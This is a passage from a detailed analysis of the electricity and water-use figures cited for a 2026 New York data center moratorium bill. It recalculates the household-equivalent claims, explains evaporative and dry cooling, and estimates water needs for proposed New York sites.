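| Projection | Electricity use | Share of U.S. electricity | Households at 10,500 kWh a year |
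|---|---|---|---|
| *A No Brainer*, AI in 2028 | 300 TWh | Not given | 28.6 million |
| Smith and colleagues, reference case for 2028 | 464 TWh | Not given | 44 million |
| Smith and colleagues, reference case for 2030 | 649 TWh | 11.8% | 62 million |
| Smith and colleagues, full range for 2030 | 521–843 TWh | 9.5–15.3% | 50–80 million |
| EPRI, range for 2030 | 380–790 TWh | 9–17% | 36–75 million |

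Even EPRI's low scenario exceeds 300 TWh by more than a quarter. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) projects that data centers will need the equivalent of 10 percent of the country's power generation in 2030, or 14 percent if they grow quickly. By comparison, 300 TWh would be about 5.5 percent of the national electricity use that Berkeley's researchers assume for that year.

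If finding 2 refers to electricity, its growth rate is close to Berkeley's new projection. Berkeley's reference case rises from about 234 TWh in 2025 to 649 TWh in 2030, or 2.8 times. The 2030 figure is equivalent to the use of about 60 million households, rather than the bill's 28 million, but Berkeley published the update four months after the bill came out.

Marshall (2026), a news article about the update, is headlined *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, but the article describes a more than doubling of data centers' share of national electricity use. In the reference case, their use more than triples, while their share grows about two and a half times because other electricity use is growing too.

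The federal agency EIA expects slower growth. Its *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers alone will use 446 to 818 TWh by 2050. The low end of that range is only slightly above the roughly 425 TWh that servers reach in 2030 in Berkeley's reference case.

Berkeley's record is a reason for caution about any of these numbers. In 2016 its researchers projected that data center electricity use would stay flat through 2020, or fall with greater efficiency, and they did not anticipate the rise of AI. Projections for the next three or four years have a firmer basis because researchers can use chip orders and construction already under way. Smith (2025), in slides titled *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, called longer forecasts "much more speculative". The 2026 update also assumes that current trends continue, without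 major changes in the power available from the grid or in regulation, such as a national moratorium like the one the letter proposed.

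## The national water figure: 18.5 million households

Finding 8 greatly overstates how much water data centers use for cooling in a year. Food & Water Watch got the figure of 18.5 million households by assuming that every AI server in the country needs as much cooling water all year as one Arizona data center used in summer. At the average rate for U.S. data centers, the same servers would need about as much water as 1.1 million households. Some other comparisons come closer to 18.5 million, such as one based on the water that utilities must be able to deliver on the hottest days, but Food & Water Watch didn't calculate its figure that way.

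### The calculation behind the number

The figure comes from *A No Brainer*, the March 2025 fact sheet that also produced the 28 million households in finding 2. Food & Water Watch started from the same 300 TWh, the top of the projected range for AI servers in 2028. It multiplied this by 2.4 gallons of water per kWh, a rate it took from Li and colleagues' paper on AI's water use:

300 billion kWh × 2.4 gallons = 720 billion gallons a year.

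Dividing 720 billion gallons by 18.5 million households gives about 38,900 gallons per household a year, or 107 gallons a day. The group's endnotes cite an indoor water standard that California agencies recommended in 2021 and Census Bureau data on households, but not the numbers it took from them. A standard of 42 gallons per person a day and an average household of 2.54 people would explain the result almost exactly:

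42 gallons × 2.54 people × 365 days = 38,938 gallons.

These two inputs are inferred from the result. Another comparison in the fact sheet supports the total per household, but not the specific values for household size and gallons per person. The group equated 580 billion gallons withdrawn for three technology companies with the needs of 15 million households, or about 38,700 gallons per household.

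Food & Water Watch wrote that AI could require "as much as" 720 billion gallons and compared this with households' "indoor needs". Krueger and Gonzalez omitted both qualifications from finding 8, which refers to the "equivalent water usage" of 18.5 million households. They also applied a number calculated for AI servers to a tripling of all data centers, as they did with the electricity figure.

The group's total of 720 billion gallons is 41 times the estimated direct water consumption of U.S. data centers in 2023, far more than a tripling could produce. Shehabi and colleagues put that year's consumption at 66 billion liters, or 17.4 billion gallons. Three times that is 52 billion gallons, which would supply 1.3 million households at 38,900 gallons each.

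It is also very large compared with the national water supply. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, cite federal research showing that public water systems in the contiguous United States withdraw an average of 35,400 million gallons a day (MGD). Their customers consume 4,219 MGD of that, and the rest returns to rivers, lakes or the ground. The 720 billion gallons a year is about 1,970 MGD. If it all evaporated, AI servers would consume nearly half as much water as everyone on public supply does now.

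### How evaporative cooling uses water

Cooling a data center takes two steps. Air or a liquid first carries heat away from the servers, usually without using up water. The building then releases that heat outdoors, and the equipment that does this determines most of the site's water use.

In a cooling tower, some of the warm water from the building evaporates into the outside air, which cools the rest. The minerals stay behind and become more concentrated, so operators can reuse the water only about three to ten times before they have to drain it and add fresh water. Withdrawal is all the water that operators add, and consumption is the part that evaporates. According to Li and colleagues, consumption is roughly 80 percent of withdrawal if the water quality is good.

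Other data centers cool with outside air and evaporate water only when necessary, such as above 85°F or when the air is too dry for the equipment. A third design, the dry cooler, works like a car radiator. It uses no water but needs more electricity, especially in hot weather. Han and colleagues cite technology companies' estimates that water-cooled data centers can use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones.

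The heat absorbed by evaporation gives a rough estimate of how much water a data center needs for cooling. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs a little under 0.7 kWh of heat, so removing 1 kWh of heat entirely by evaporation takes about 1.5 liters. A site needs less water if cool outside air removes some of the heat, and more if its chillers (large refrigeration machines) add heat.

The usual measure of a data center's on-site water use is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters it uses for each kWh its computing equipment uses. Li and colleagues list Microsoft's annual average WUE for U.S. sites already in operation, which ranges from 0.13 liters per kWh in Wyoming and 0.14 in Virginia to 0.95 in Washington State and 1.63 in Arizona. Climate doesn't explain all of the variation, since Microsoft's average is only 0.25 in Texas, which is also hot.

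Companies also differ in what they count toward WUE, with some including only the water lost at the site and others including all water withdrawn. *Reviewing Fleet Average Onsite Water and Infrastructure Energy Efficiency*, a comparison of 20 large operators, adds that companies almost never separate drinking water from recycled wastewater, although the two affect local supply differently.

### Where the 2.4 gallons came from

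The figure of 2.4 gallons (9 liters) per kWh is for "a large commercial datacenter during the summer in Arizona". It is the top of the range in the 2025 *Communications of the ACM* version of Li and colleagues' paper, which is about 1 to 9 liters that data centers can evaporate per kWh of server energy. The low end, 1 liter, is Google's worldwide average over a full year.

The original sentence begins with "On average", which may have misled readers into treating 9 liters as an annual rate. Food & Water Watch wrote "up to 2.4 gallons", so it understood that the figure was the top of a range. But it then applied that rate to 300 TWh, a full year of electricity for servers nationwide. The result would be possible, even as a maximum, only if every AI server ran in Arizona summer conditions all year.

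Li and colleagues assumed 1 liter per kWh, not 9, when they estimated how much water AI would consume worldwide in 2027. They based that assumption on reports from Google and the data center company Equinix. Citing the Berkeley report, they also wrote that direct water consumption for AI in the United States could exceed 0.2 billion cubic meters, or about 53 billion gallons, in 2028. Food & Water Watch's figure, which measures almost the same thing, is nearly 14 times as high.

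The 9 liters per kWh may be too high even for a hot month in Arizona. Evaporating that much water would remove about 6 kWh of heat for every kWh the servers use. The hot, dry air and heat from chillers would increase evaporation, but probably not by that much. For comparison, Han and colleagues estimate that a data center planned in Leesburg, Virginia, would use 1.15 liters per kWh on its peak day.

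One possible explanation is that the 9 liters include water used at power plants. Kerri Hickenbottom, a coauthor of the Arizona study that Li and colleagues cite, said in an interview for the University of Arizona's *More Circularity, Less Drain* that about 2.4 gallons (9 liters) are used per kWh of energy "produced". That sounds more like electricity generation than cooling. But she didn't link the number to the study in the interview, so the match may be a coincidence.

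Even if the 9-liter figure is correct, the annual average would be lower. Using monthly data from the same study, Han and colleagues found that a Phoenix data center with cooling towers had a WUE in its peak month 1.46 times its average. If that site reached 9 liters in its peak month, it would average about 6 over the year, still nearly four times Microsoft's Arizona average.

### The average for U.S. data centers

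Dividing Shehabi and colleagues' figure of 66 billion liters of water for 2023 by the 176 TWh of electricity that data centers used that year gives about 0.37 liters per kWh. The bill's figure is based on 9 liters per kWh, 24 times as much.

However, the 176 TWh includes electricity for cooling and other building systems, while WUE is normally based only on the electricity used by computing equipment. The researchers estimated that data centers used 1.4 kWh for each kWh of computing, which puts the computing equipment at about 126 TWh. Dividing 66 billion liters by this gives 0.53 liters per kWh. This rate suits the 300 TWh better because that figure covers only servers.

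The water total is a modeled estimate because few operators publish measurements for each site. Shehabi and colleagues simulated different types of data centers and cooling systems using data from 965 weather stations, then weighted the results by where data centers are and which systems they use. They assumed that cooling systems work as designed, which they say is rarely the case. They also say that their water use for one common design may be too low. Correcting it would raise the average WUE for hyperscale data centers, the very large sites run by big technology companies, from 0.32 to 0.40.

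Company reports give a similar rate. Han and colleagues collected 2024 figures from five hyperscale operators and seven colocation companies, which rent out space for other firms' servers. The WUEs ranged from 0.06 to 1.36, averaging 0.55 for the hyperscale operators and 0.65 for the colocation companies. Assuming smaller data centers used no water, the researchers calculated a national average of about 0.53.

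That matches the rate derived from the Berkeley report, although the two teams used different methods. The agreement is only partly reassuring because the hyperscale companies account for about 86 percent of their part of the industry, but the colocation companies account for only 22 percent of theirs. Han and colleagues also interpret Berkeley's published WUE of just over 0.36 as a rate per kWh of computing, which leads to lower water totals than Berkeley's.

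Han and colleagues calculated the highest national average, a WUE of about 1.58, from state-by-state rates in a 2025 *Nature Sustainability* study by Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues that modeled the environmental effects of AI servers. This average is three times the one from company reports. Han and colleagues treated it as a rough check because modeled rates can differ substantially from actual water use. Even this highest average, 1.58 liters, is less than a fifth of the 9 liters that Food & Water Watch used.

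The estimate for a single data center depends heavily on the assumed rate of water use per kWh. EPRI (2025) calculates that a 150 MW site would use about 340,000 gallons a day at 0.36 liters per kWh. At 9 liters per kWh, it would use about 8.6 million. According to Han and colleagues, some of the largest planned data centers may need as much as 8 million gallons a day, but only on their peak days.

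### Recalculating the household equivalent

The table below keeps Food & Water Watch's 300 TWh and varies the rate of water use. The fourth column uses the group's implied 38,900 gallons per household a year. The last column assumes a round 300 gallons per household a day, or 109,500 a year, to allow for outdoor uses such as watering lawns.

| Basis of the rate | Liters per kWh | Water for 300 TWh, billion gallons | Households at 38,900 gallons a year | Households at 300 gallons a day |
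|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Arizona data center in summer | 9 | 720 | 18.5 million | 6.6 million |
| Microsoft's annual average in Arizona | 1.63 | 129 | 3.3 million | 1.2 million |
| Average from the *Nature Sustainability* rates | 1.58 | 125 | 3.2 million | 1.1 million |
| Google's annual average worldwide | 1 | 79 | 2.0 million | 0.7 million |
| U.S. average per kWh of computing | 0.53 | 42 | 1.1 million | 0.4 million |
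| U.S. average per kWh of all data center electricity | 0.37 | 30 | 0.8 million | 0.3 million |

The 300 gallons a day is an assumption, not a measured national average. As a check, New York City delivers roughly 1,000 MGD to nearly 9 million residents, according to Han and colleagues, or about 280 gallons a day for a household of 2.54 people. That total includes water for businesses, so households there use less, but New York also has fewer lawns than most of the country. For the national average, the answer probably lies between the last two columns.

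Assuming that a household uses 300 gallons a day, instead of an indoor standard, cuts every result by nearly two-thirds. Replacing the Arizona summer rate of water use with the U.S. average per kWh of computing has a much larger effect, cutting the result by 94 percent.

Finding 8 refers to all data centers, so the projections for the whole industry are also relevant. Shehabi and colleagues expected average WUE to rise to between 0.45 and 0.48 liters per kilowatt-hour by 2028, partly because more AI servers would use liquid cooling. Multiplying those rates by their projected 325 to 580 TWh gives 146 to 278 billion liters, or about 39 to 74 billion gallons. The range of 38 to 73 billion gallons for 2028 comes from this calculation, with slightly different rounding. Li and colleagues give Berkeley's projection as about 150 to 280 billion liters.

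If each household uses 38,900 gallons a year, 39 to 74 billion gallons would supply 1 million to 1.9 million households. At 300 gallons a day per household, the same volume would supply about 350,000 to 670,000. If the WUE applies only to computing electricity, as Han and colleagues assume, the total falls to about 33 to 54 billion gallons.

The newer electricity forecasts don't change this estimate much. In their central projection, Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use 464 TWh of electricity in 2028, near the middle of the earlier range. With the same WUE of 0.45 to 0.48, data centers would consume about 55 to 59 billion gallons of water that year.

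### Water that evaporates and water that returns

Food & Water Watch compared the water that data centers evaporate with the water that households take from the tap. Most tap water goes down a drain, and treatment plants return it to rivers or the sea. Han and colleagues estimate that urban homes consume 5 to 15 percent of the water they take, compared with 70 to 90 percent for data centers. The comparison therefore understates data centers' water use relative to homes, which partly offsets the exaggerated rate.

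Basing the comparison on withdrawal makes only a modest difference. If data centers evaporate 42 billion gallons and this is three-quarters of the water they take in, they withdraw 56 billion gallons, the amount 1.4 million households use under the group's standard.

The answer changes far more when the water AI servers consume is compared with the water households consume. A household that uses 38,900 gallons a year and consumes 10 percent of it would consume about 3,900 gallons. The 42 billion gallons that AI servers evaporate would then equal the consumption of 10.8 million households. The result would be 21.6 million households if each consumed 5 percent of the water it used, and 7.2 million if each consumed 15 percent.

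The bill's 18.5 million falls within that range only by coincidence. If Food & Water Watch had divided its 720 billion gallons by the water a household consumes, it would have gotten about 185 million households, more than the United States has. The range is also uncertain because the indoor standard excludes lawns and gardens, which account for much of the water homes consume. For homes that use 300 gallons a day and consume 10 percent of it, the equivalent is 3.8 million households.

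The more useful comparison depends on the place. Consumption matters most where towns downstream rely on the water that homes upstream return to a river. In a coastal city that discharges treated wastewater into the sea, that water doesn't add to anyone's supply, so withdrawal is a better guide. Readers of finding 8 are likely to think of the water that comes out of their taps.

### Water used at power plants

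Including the water that power plants use to generate electricity for data centers would also bring the total closer to 720 billion gallons. Shehabi and colleagues estimated this indirect consumption at nearly 800 billion liters (about 211 billion gallons) in 2023, about 12 times what data centers used on site. That equals the indoor use of 5.4 million households.

More than half of that may depend on how researchers treat hydropower. Shehabi and colleagues counted water that evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, which raised their estimate to 4.52 liters per kWh. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that two other federal sources leave hydropower out of their baseline figures. On that basis, plants that generate electricity from heat consume about 0.47 gallons (1.8 liters) per kWh.

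There are reasonable arguments for both methods. Reservoirs lose water to evaporation, and their dams supply electricity to data centers along with everyone else. But many reservoirs also store drinking water or control floods, and they would lose about as much water if the data centers closed.

For 300 TWh, the two rates give about 358 billion and 142 billion gallons. Adding 42 billion gallons for on-site cooling brings the totals to 400 billion and 184 billion, equal to the indoor use of 10.3 million and 4.7 million households. Counting the electricity used for cooling and other building systems would raise both totals. Using Berkeley's rates, Li and colleagues estimate the combined direct and indirect water consumption of AI in the United States at up to about 2 billion cubic meters in 2028, or roughly 530 billion gallons, equal to the indoor use of 13.6 million households.

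Even this high estimate is below 720 billion gallons. It also doesn't support finding 8, because it includes water used to generate electricity, while finding 8 covers only server cooling. Food & Water Watch made the same distinction, writing that the 720 billion gallons was for cooling the servers and that generating their electricity would take additional water. Most of the water used at power plants isn't drinking water, so it competes less directly with household supply.

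### Capacity for the hottest days

Annual totals don't show peak demand, which can be a serious problem for local water utilities. A utility has to build enough treatment plants, pumps, pipes and storage tanks for the day its customers use the most water. Many data centers use the most water during heat waves, when homes and businesses are also using more.

Engineers measure this with a peaking factor, the highest daily use divided by average daily use. Han and colleagues estimate it at 3 to 10 for data centers, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for other public water users as a group. At a data center in West Des Moines, Iowa, water use in the highest month was 4.3 times the monthly average. Because use also varies within the month, the researchers estimate a daily peaking factor of at least 6.45.

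A data center that uses little water over the year can have a higher peaking factor. One planned AI data center in Wisconsin would use only about 23,000 gallons on an average day because the climate is cold enough for it to run without water cooling for most of the year. But the capacity requested for it was 700,000 gallons a day, about 30 times its average use. The utility has to be able to supply that amount even if the data center needs it for only a few days.

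Han and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the paper behind the 2.4-gallon figure, estimated how much new water capacity U.S. data centers would need between 2024 and 2030. Their estimate is a better argument for concern about data centers' water use than the 720 billion gallons. They started with companies' reported water use, applied the growth rates in Berkeley's 2024 report, extended to 2030, and multiplied average daily withdrawals by a peaking factor of 4.5.

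The table shows their baseline results in millions of gallons a day. For these, they assume that each type of data center keeps using as much water per kWh as in 2024.

| Growth in computing | Average withdrawal, 2024 | Average withdrawal, 2030 | Capacity needed, 2024 | Capacity needed, 2030 | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68 | 223 | 306 | 1,003 | 697 |
| Middle | 74 | 312 | 332 | 1,406 | 1,074 |
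| High | 79 | 402 | 357 | 1,809 | 1,451 |

The range of 697 to 1,451 MGD is the new capacity that water systems need for peak days. It is comparable to New York City's average supply of about 1,000 MGD, but average withdrawals grow by only 155 to 323 MGD. Multiplying the new capacity by 365 to get an annual total would therefore overstate the added water use by a factor of 4.5.

The researchers expect data centers to withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons and consume 60 to 110 billion in 2030. That would be 0.6 to 1.1 percent of current withdrawals by public water systems and 4 to 7 percent of their consumption. The bill implies 720 billion gallons, which is more than the 660 billion that data centers would draw in the high-growth case even if every one used its full peak capacity every day of the year.

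Measuring data centers by their water capacity makes them look much larger relative to homes. Dividing the 697 to 1,451 MGD by 107 gallons a day gives 6.5 to 13.6 million households. This compares data centers' peak use with households' average use, the same kind of mismatch as in finding 3's electricity comparison. If household use doubles on a peak day, an increase in the middle of the range for other water users, the equivalent is 3.3 to 6.8 million households.

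The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If data centers cut their water use per kWh by 10 percent a year, the new capacity needed falls to between 227 and 604 MGD. With the *Nature Sustainability* rates, it rises to between 1,767 and 3,730 MGD. The peaking factor of 4.5 is also a judgment based on few public records, because companies rarely disclose their peak use. The national sum includes reserves that data centers may never draw on, and peak days will fall on different dates in different regions.

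Growth in electricity use is also uncertain. Han and colleagues extended Berkeley's 2024 projections to 2030, which gives a range of about 415 to 932 TWh. The newer range from Smith and colleagues is narrower, and their central projection of 649 TWh is close to the midpoint of the older one. The middle estimate of 1,074 MGD may therefore be a better guide than the low or high estimate.

Han and colleagues value the new capacity in their baseline at $7 billion to $58 billion, based on a cost of $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day. Actual spending could be lower because some utilities have spare capacity, but others have very little. In Newton County, Georgia, a data center developer asked for about 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the local water authority said, "we just don't have the water".

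Even with enough money, expanding the water supply may take years. A project in Lebanon, Indiana, will take about six years and cost more than $1 billion to add 25 MGD of supply. One data center there has reserved 8 MGD, with delivery expected in 2031. Developers who can't get enough water can switch to dry cooling, but their data centers will then use more electricity on the hot days when the power grid is under the most strain.

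## How much water data centers in New York would use

If developers built all 9,000 MW of data centers and cooled them like the average U.S. data center, the sites would evaporate about 21 million gallons of water a day (MGD), roughly 2 percent of New York City's supply. The real figure would probably be lower, because New York's climate is cool and the best-documented proposal would use almost no water on site. The bill's findings don't include an amount for New York, so an estimate has to start from the data centers' electricity use.

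### From megawatts to gallons

Running at full power all year, 9,000 MW would use 78.8 TWh. At the U.S. average of 0.37 liters per kWh of data center electricity, that comes to

78.8 billion kWh × 0.37 liters = 29.2 billion liters a year,

or 7.7 billion gallons, which is 21 MGD. At 9 liters per kWh, the Arizona summer rate behind the bill's 18.5 million households, the answer is about 514 MGD. New York City's system supplies roughly 1,000 MGD, so the second figure is about half of it.

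NYISO's 2025 baseline forecast has large loads using 19.2 TWh of electricity in 2035. At the same two rates, that would take 5 million or 125 million gallons of water a day. Excluding Micron's chip factories, which are among those loads, lowers the figures to about 3 million and 76 million gallons a day.

These estimates assume that developers build every project and run it at full capacity. At a load factor of 0.8, the 21 MGD would fall to 17. The estimates also count only water that evaporates. If that is three-quarters of what the sites take in, withdrawals would be about 28 MGD. The estimates are for an average day, and the hottest days could require several times as much water.

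The biggest simplification is using one national rate for sites with very different cooling systems. Han and colleagues list water and electricity use for 12 companies. The 9,000 MW of data centers would evaporate about 2.5 MGD if every site used as little water per unit of electricity as the lowest of these companies, and about 71 MGD if every site used as much as the highest. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, found that differences in study design alone could change a U.S. estimate about 24-fold.

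### Closed-loop and dry cooling

Developers often describe new data centers as "closed-loop". The loops inside the building can recirculate the same liquid for years, but these data centers' water use still depends mostly on how they release heat outdoors.

Dry coolers and closed-circuit cooling towers both keep their liquid inside pipes, so both are closed-loop. But the tower sprays water over the pipes, and much of that water evaporates. Some dry coolers also spray water into the incoming air on hot days. Masanet therefore warns analysts against assuming that closed-loop systems use no water.

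Filling the loops takes little water. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop in a data center with 100 MW of computing equipment needs at most about 1.5 million liters (400,000 gallons) to fill, as much as eight average homes use indoors in a year. Filling the loops in 90 such data centers would take less than two days' worth of the 21 MGD.

Closed-loop systems would lose little water even if, as Food and Water Watch objects, they commonly lose 25 percent of it each month. A site with 500 MW of computing equipment might hold 2 million gallons at Masanet's upper estimate, so at that rate it would lose an average of about 16,000 gallons a day. The group's stronger objection is that some closed-loop systems still rely on evaporation.

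### What dry cooling costs in electricity

*Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) models a data center with 200 MW of computing equipment in southeast Michigan, where the climate is cool and humid, like much of upstate New York's. In the model, replacing water-cooled chillers with air-cooled ones cut on-site water consumption by 97 percent, from 4.7 million gallons a day to about 150,000, but raised electricity use by 32 percent, an average of 112 MW more for the same computing.

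That is close to a worst case, because Alston and colleagues took their efficiency figures for both designs from the upper end of published ranges. Measured differences can be much smaller. Han and colleagues cite a company with two data centers in Nevada, where the one that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6 to 10 percent more electricity per unit of computing over the year than the other.

Newer AI servers may reduce the penalty further because liquid cooling lets them run warmer. Masanet calculates that a system supplying liquid at 45°C could rely on dry coolers until the outside air reached about 40°C (104°F), which is rare in New York. But air still cools about a fifth of the load or more in liquid-cooled racks, according to Han and colleagues, and that part may need chillers.

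The 9,000 MW already includes power for cooling, so dry cooling wouldn't raise that total but would leave developers with less power for computing.

### What developers have said about their projects

Stream Data Centers' plan for the STAMP industrial park in Genesee County has the clearest numbers. Investigative Post's *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (2025) reports that the company's earlier 250 MW version would have used 10,000 gallons a day, and the 500 MW version would use 20,000. At full power, either version would use about 0.006 liters per kWh, one-sixtieth of the U.S. average. Scott gives a general figure of 5 million gallons a day for very large data centers, 250 times what Stream expects to use.

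The low number is plausible only if Stream uses dry cooling. At the national average rate, a 500 MW site would evaporate about 1.2 million gallons a day. rachbarnhart's Substack post *Let's Talk About STAMP* reports that Genesee County has committed only 200,000 gallons a day to the whole park, where an Edwards Vacuum factory uses 30,000. The post also says the data center won't use water for cooling, which will increase its power use.

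Yet descriptions of the cooling system conflict. Stream has promised a "closed loop air cooling system" and "very minimal water", according to Orleans Hub's *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers ‘generational revenue’ for Genesee County*. A May draft of the Town of Alabama's *Supplemental Findings Statement* (2026) calls it a "closed-loop evaporative cooling system" and mentions water vapor. According to the draft, the project won't involve long-term groundwater withdrawal, but the water could come from the county's system instead.

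The town may have used the wrong term, or Stream may plan to evaporate water only in hot weather. The second possibility would matter for the local supply because Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of computing equipment with evaporative cooling needs 0.5 to 2.5 MGD of capacity for peak days. Evaporative cooling would also produce more wastewater. Scott reports that the federal government withdrew permission for a pipeline that would have carried up to 6 MGD of wastewater from the park through a wildlife refuge.

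TeraWulf has leased a former coal plant on Cayuga Lake in Lansing, with access to 400 MW of power. Scott notes that the company could reuse the plant's lake intake for cooling, but gives no volume. Once-through cooling would pump in cold lake water, warm it and return it. Removing 400 MW of heat this way would take about 218 MGD if the water warmed by 10°C. Almost none of that withdrawal would evaporate on site, so the project would consume very little water, although the warmer water could affect the lake.

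Two projects in Wisconsin, another Great Lakes state, suggest that Stream's figure isn't unusual. According to the Daily Reporter (2026), Microsoft's Mount Pleasant site is expected to use 8.44 million gallons a year, or about 23,000 gallons a day, and return about 6 million gallons a year of that to the municipal system. Vantage expects its Port Washington data center to use about 22,000 gallons a day at peak. The newspaper equates that with the use of 65 typical homes, but the bill's household comparison implies 107 gallons a day per home, which would make it about 206 homes.

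Microsoft's average also doesn't show peak demand. It matches the average for the Wisconsin AI data center that, according to Han and colleagues, needs 700,000 gallons a day of capacity, and the two are probably the same site. In a Wisconsin town of about 12,000 people, a developer asked for 1.2 million gallons a day, reportedly for cooling, and later said the water was for fighting fires. The town's water system had less than 2 million gallons a day to spare.

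### Where New York falls in the range

The table applies five water-use rates to the 9,000 MW and to the 19.2 TWh in NYISO's forecast. The rates are in liters per kWh of total electricity, including electricity used for cooling.

| Basis of the rate | Liters per kWh | 9,000 MW at full power, MGD | 2025 baseline for 2035, MGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream's stated use at STAMP | 0.006 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
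| Air-cooled chillers in the Michigan model | 0.05 | 3 | 0.7 |
| U.S. average | 0.37 | 21 | 5 |
| Water-cooled chillers in the Michigan model | 2.1 | 120 | 29 |
| Arizona data center in summer | 9 | 514 | 125 |

New York's water use should fall within the first three rows if other developers propose designs like Stream's. But one proposal is weak evidence about dozens of projects, and developers who choose cooling towers to save electricity could push the total above 21 MGD. Even then, 120 MGD would be hard to reach because every site would need the least efficient version of a water-cooled design, and nothing in New York's climate supports the estimate in the last row.

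A cool climate doesn't guarantee low water use. Alston and colleagues also modeled a data center that switched to outside air whenever conditions allowed, which was on only 25 percent of days because the air was often too humid. Their humidity rule allowed outside-air cooling on just 3 percent of December days and was probably too strict in winter, when cold air becomes much drier as it warms indoors.

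### Water used at power plants

Most of the water used for a dry-cooled data center is used off site, to generate its electricity. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard estimated that operating 472 large U.S. data centers takes about 300 billion liters of water a year, roughly three-quarters of it for generating electricity, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). Food and Water Watch cites a similar share, 71 percent, from the *Nature Sustainability* study of AI servers.

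Guidi and Dominici's total implies about 75 billion liters of water used on site and 225 billion at power plants. The on-site figure is close to the Berkeley researchers' 66 billion for 2023, but the power plant figure is far below their nearly 800 billion. Much of that gap could come from differences in how the two studies treated hydropower or in which data centers they included.

Applying the national three-to-one ratio to New York would add about 63 MGD to the 21 MGD on site. But New York gets a far larger share of its electricity from hydropower than the country as a whole does, so the result depends on how researchers count evaporation from reservoirs. Masanet cites U.S. figures of 84 liters per kWh if researchers attribute all the evaporation to hydropower, and 4.32 if they subtract what would have evaporated without the dam and divide the rest among the reservoir's uses. Alston and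 colleagues use zero, because generating more electricity at a hydroelectric plant barely changes evaporation.

If hydropower supplied a fifth of the electricity for the 9,000 MW, it would account for 959 MGD under the first method, 49 under the second and nothing under the third. The lower figures suit New York better because its largest hydroelectric plants are on the Niagara and St. Lawrence rivers, which drain the Great Lakes, and the lakes would lose water to evaporation with or without the plants.

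A water estimate is also more useful if it considers which plants would produce the additional electricity. In the Michigan model, hydroelectric and nuclear plants already run near full capacity, and gas plants adjust their output to meet demand. New York's grid works much the same way, so new data centers would draw mainly on gas plants until the state built other sources.

The added generation in Michigan consumed about 1.45 liters of water per kWh. At that rate, supplying 9,000 MW would consume about 83 MGD at power plants. New York's figure would probably be lower, since Michigan burns coal and New York has closed its coal plants. For Stream's 500 MW, the same rate gives 4.6 MGD at power plants, compared with 0.02 MGD at the site. Dry cooling still saves water overall. In the Michigan model, it raised consumption at power plants by 32 percent but cut the total by 44 percent.

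### What state permits reveal

New York requires a permit for any non-agricultural system able to withdraw 100,000 gallons of water a day or more, according to the Conference of Great Lakes St. Lawrence Governors & Premiers' *Data Centers in the Great Lakes St. Lawrence Region*. The threshold is based on capacity, so a system that rarely withdraws that much still needs a permit. Applicants must show that the supply is adequate, that they couldn't reasonably avoid the withdrawal through efficiency or conservation, and that the withdrawal won't significantly harm the source. The state also requires reporting of withdrawals.

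A lake intake at Lansing would fall under these rules. Most data centers probably wouldn't need their own permit, because they buy water from a public supplier, which holds the permit. Every company whose water sources Han and colleagues could identify got more than 93 percent of its water from municipal systems. The supplier's reported total doesn't show how much went to a data center. Stream's 20,000 gallons a day would be well below the threshold even if the company pumped the water itself.

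Under an agreement among the Great Lakes states, a state must notify the other states and two Canadian provinces and let them comment before it approves a new use in the basin that consumes more than 5 MGD. At the U.S. average rate, a data center would need about 2,100 MW to reach that level, more than any single request in NYISO's queue. With the water-cooled chillers in the Michigan model, about 380 MW would be enough.

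The water figures most useful to a town are often missing from public records. Han and colleagues report that most operators publish only annual totals, often for the whole company. A separate bill sponsored by Gonzalez would require data centers using more than 5 MW to report their expected water consumption to the Public Service Commission before construction. Scott reports that the bill was still in committee in April 2026. Unless it passes or the studies the state has ordered collect the data, residents will depend largely on what developers choose to include in local filings.

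## The figures in the June 2026 bill and the July executive order

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2026 contains none of S9144's figures because its sponsors left out the findings. Supporters kept using versions of the numbers in speeches and letters. Governor Hochul's July executive order cited a larger total from the same NYISO queue.

### How supporters restated the figures

Supporters' figure for New York changed between March and June. Krueger and Kelles used 9.5 GW in their op-ed of 5 March, and Gonzalez used 11 GW at a rally in Albany in May. On 5 June, her office put the total at 9,682 MW from 28 large data centers (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

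The lower number may come from an older list with a stricter definition of a data center. In May, Gonzalez had counted 48 data centers, which is the number of entries of every kind in the queue at the end of 2025. If only 28 of those 48 were data centers, their 9,682 MW would be 81 percent of the year-end total of 11,946 MW, close to the share French reported in December. But that list would have been about five months old by June.

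Gonzalez's office also wrote that the 28 data centers were "estimated to add" this demand to the grid, which repeats the bill's mistake of treating requests as a forecast.

Its national claim put data centers at 4 percent of the country's energy demand, "on track to triple this amount in the next three years". This was better than finding 2 because it correctly applied the tripling to demand instead of the number of data centers. The 4 percent is a share of electricity, not of all energy, and it was out of date, since Berkeley's newer projections imply more than 5.5 percent for 2026. Tripling 4 percent gives 12 percent, which is about the same as Berkeley's central projection for 2030.

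Food & Water Watch repeated the figure of 18.5 million households in its April fact sheet. Gonzalez said only that data centers use "billions of gallons of water a year" in the June release. That wording is vague but consistent with the Berkeley estimate of 17.4 billion gallons consumed on site in 2023.

### What opponents objected to

The bill's best-known critics focused more on jobs and investment than on energy and water use. Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State wrote that the bill's "expansive and unworkable mandates" would damage economic development, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, worried about losing construction work during the pause but did not oppose the rest of the bill.

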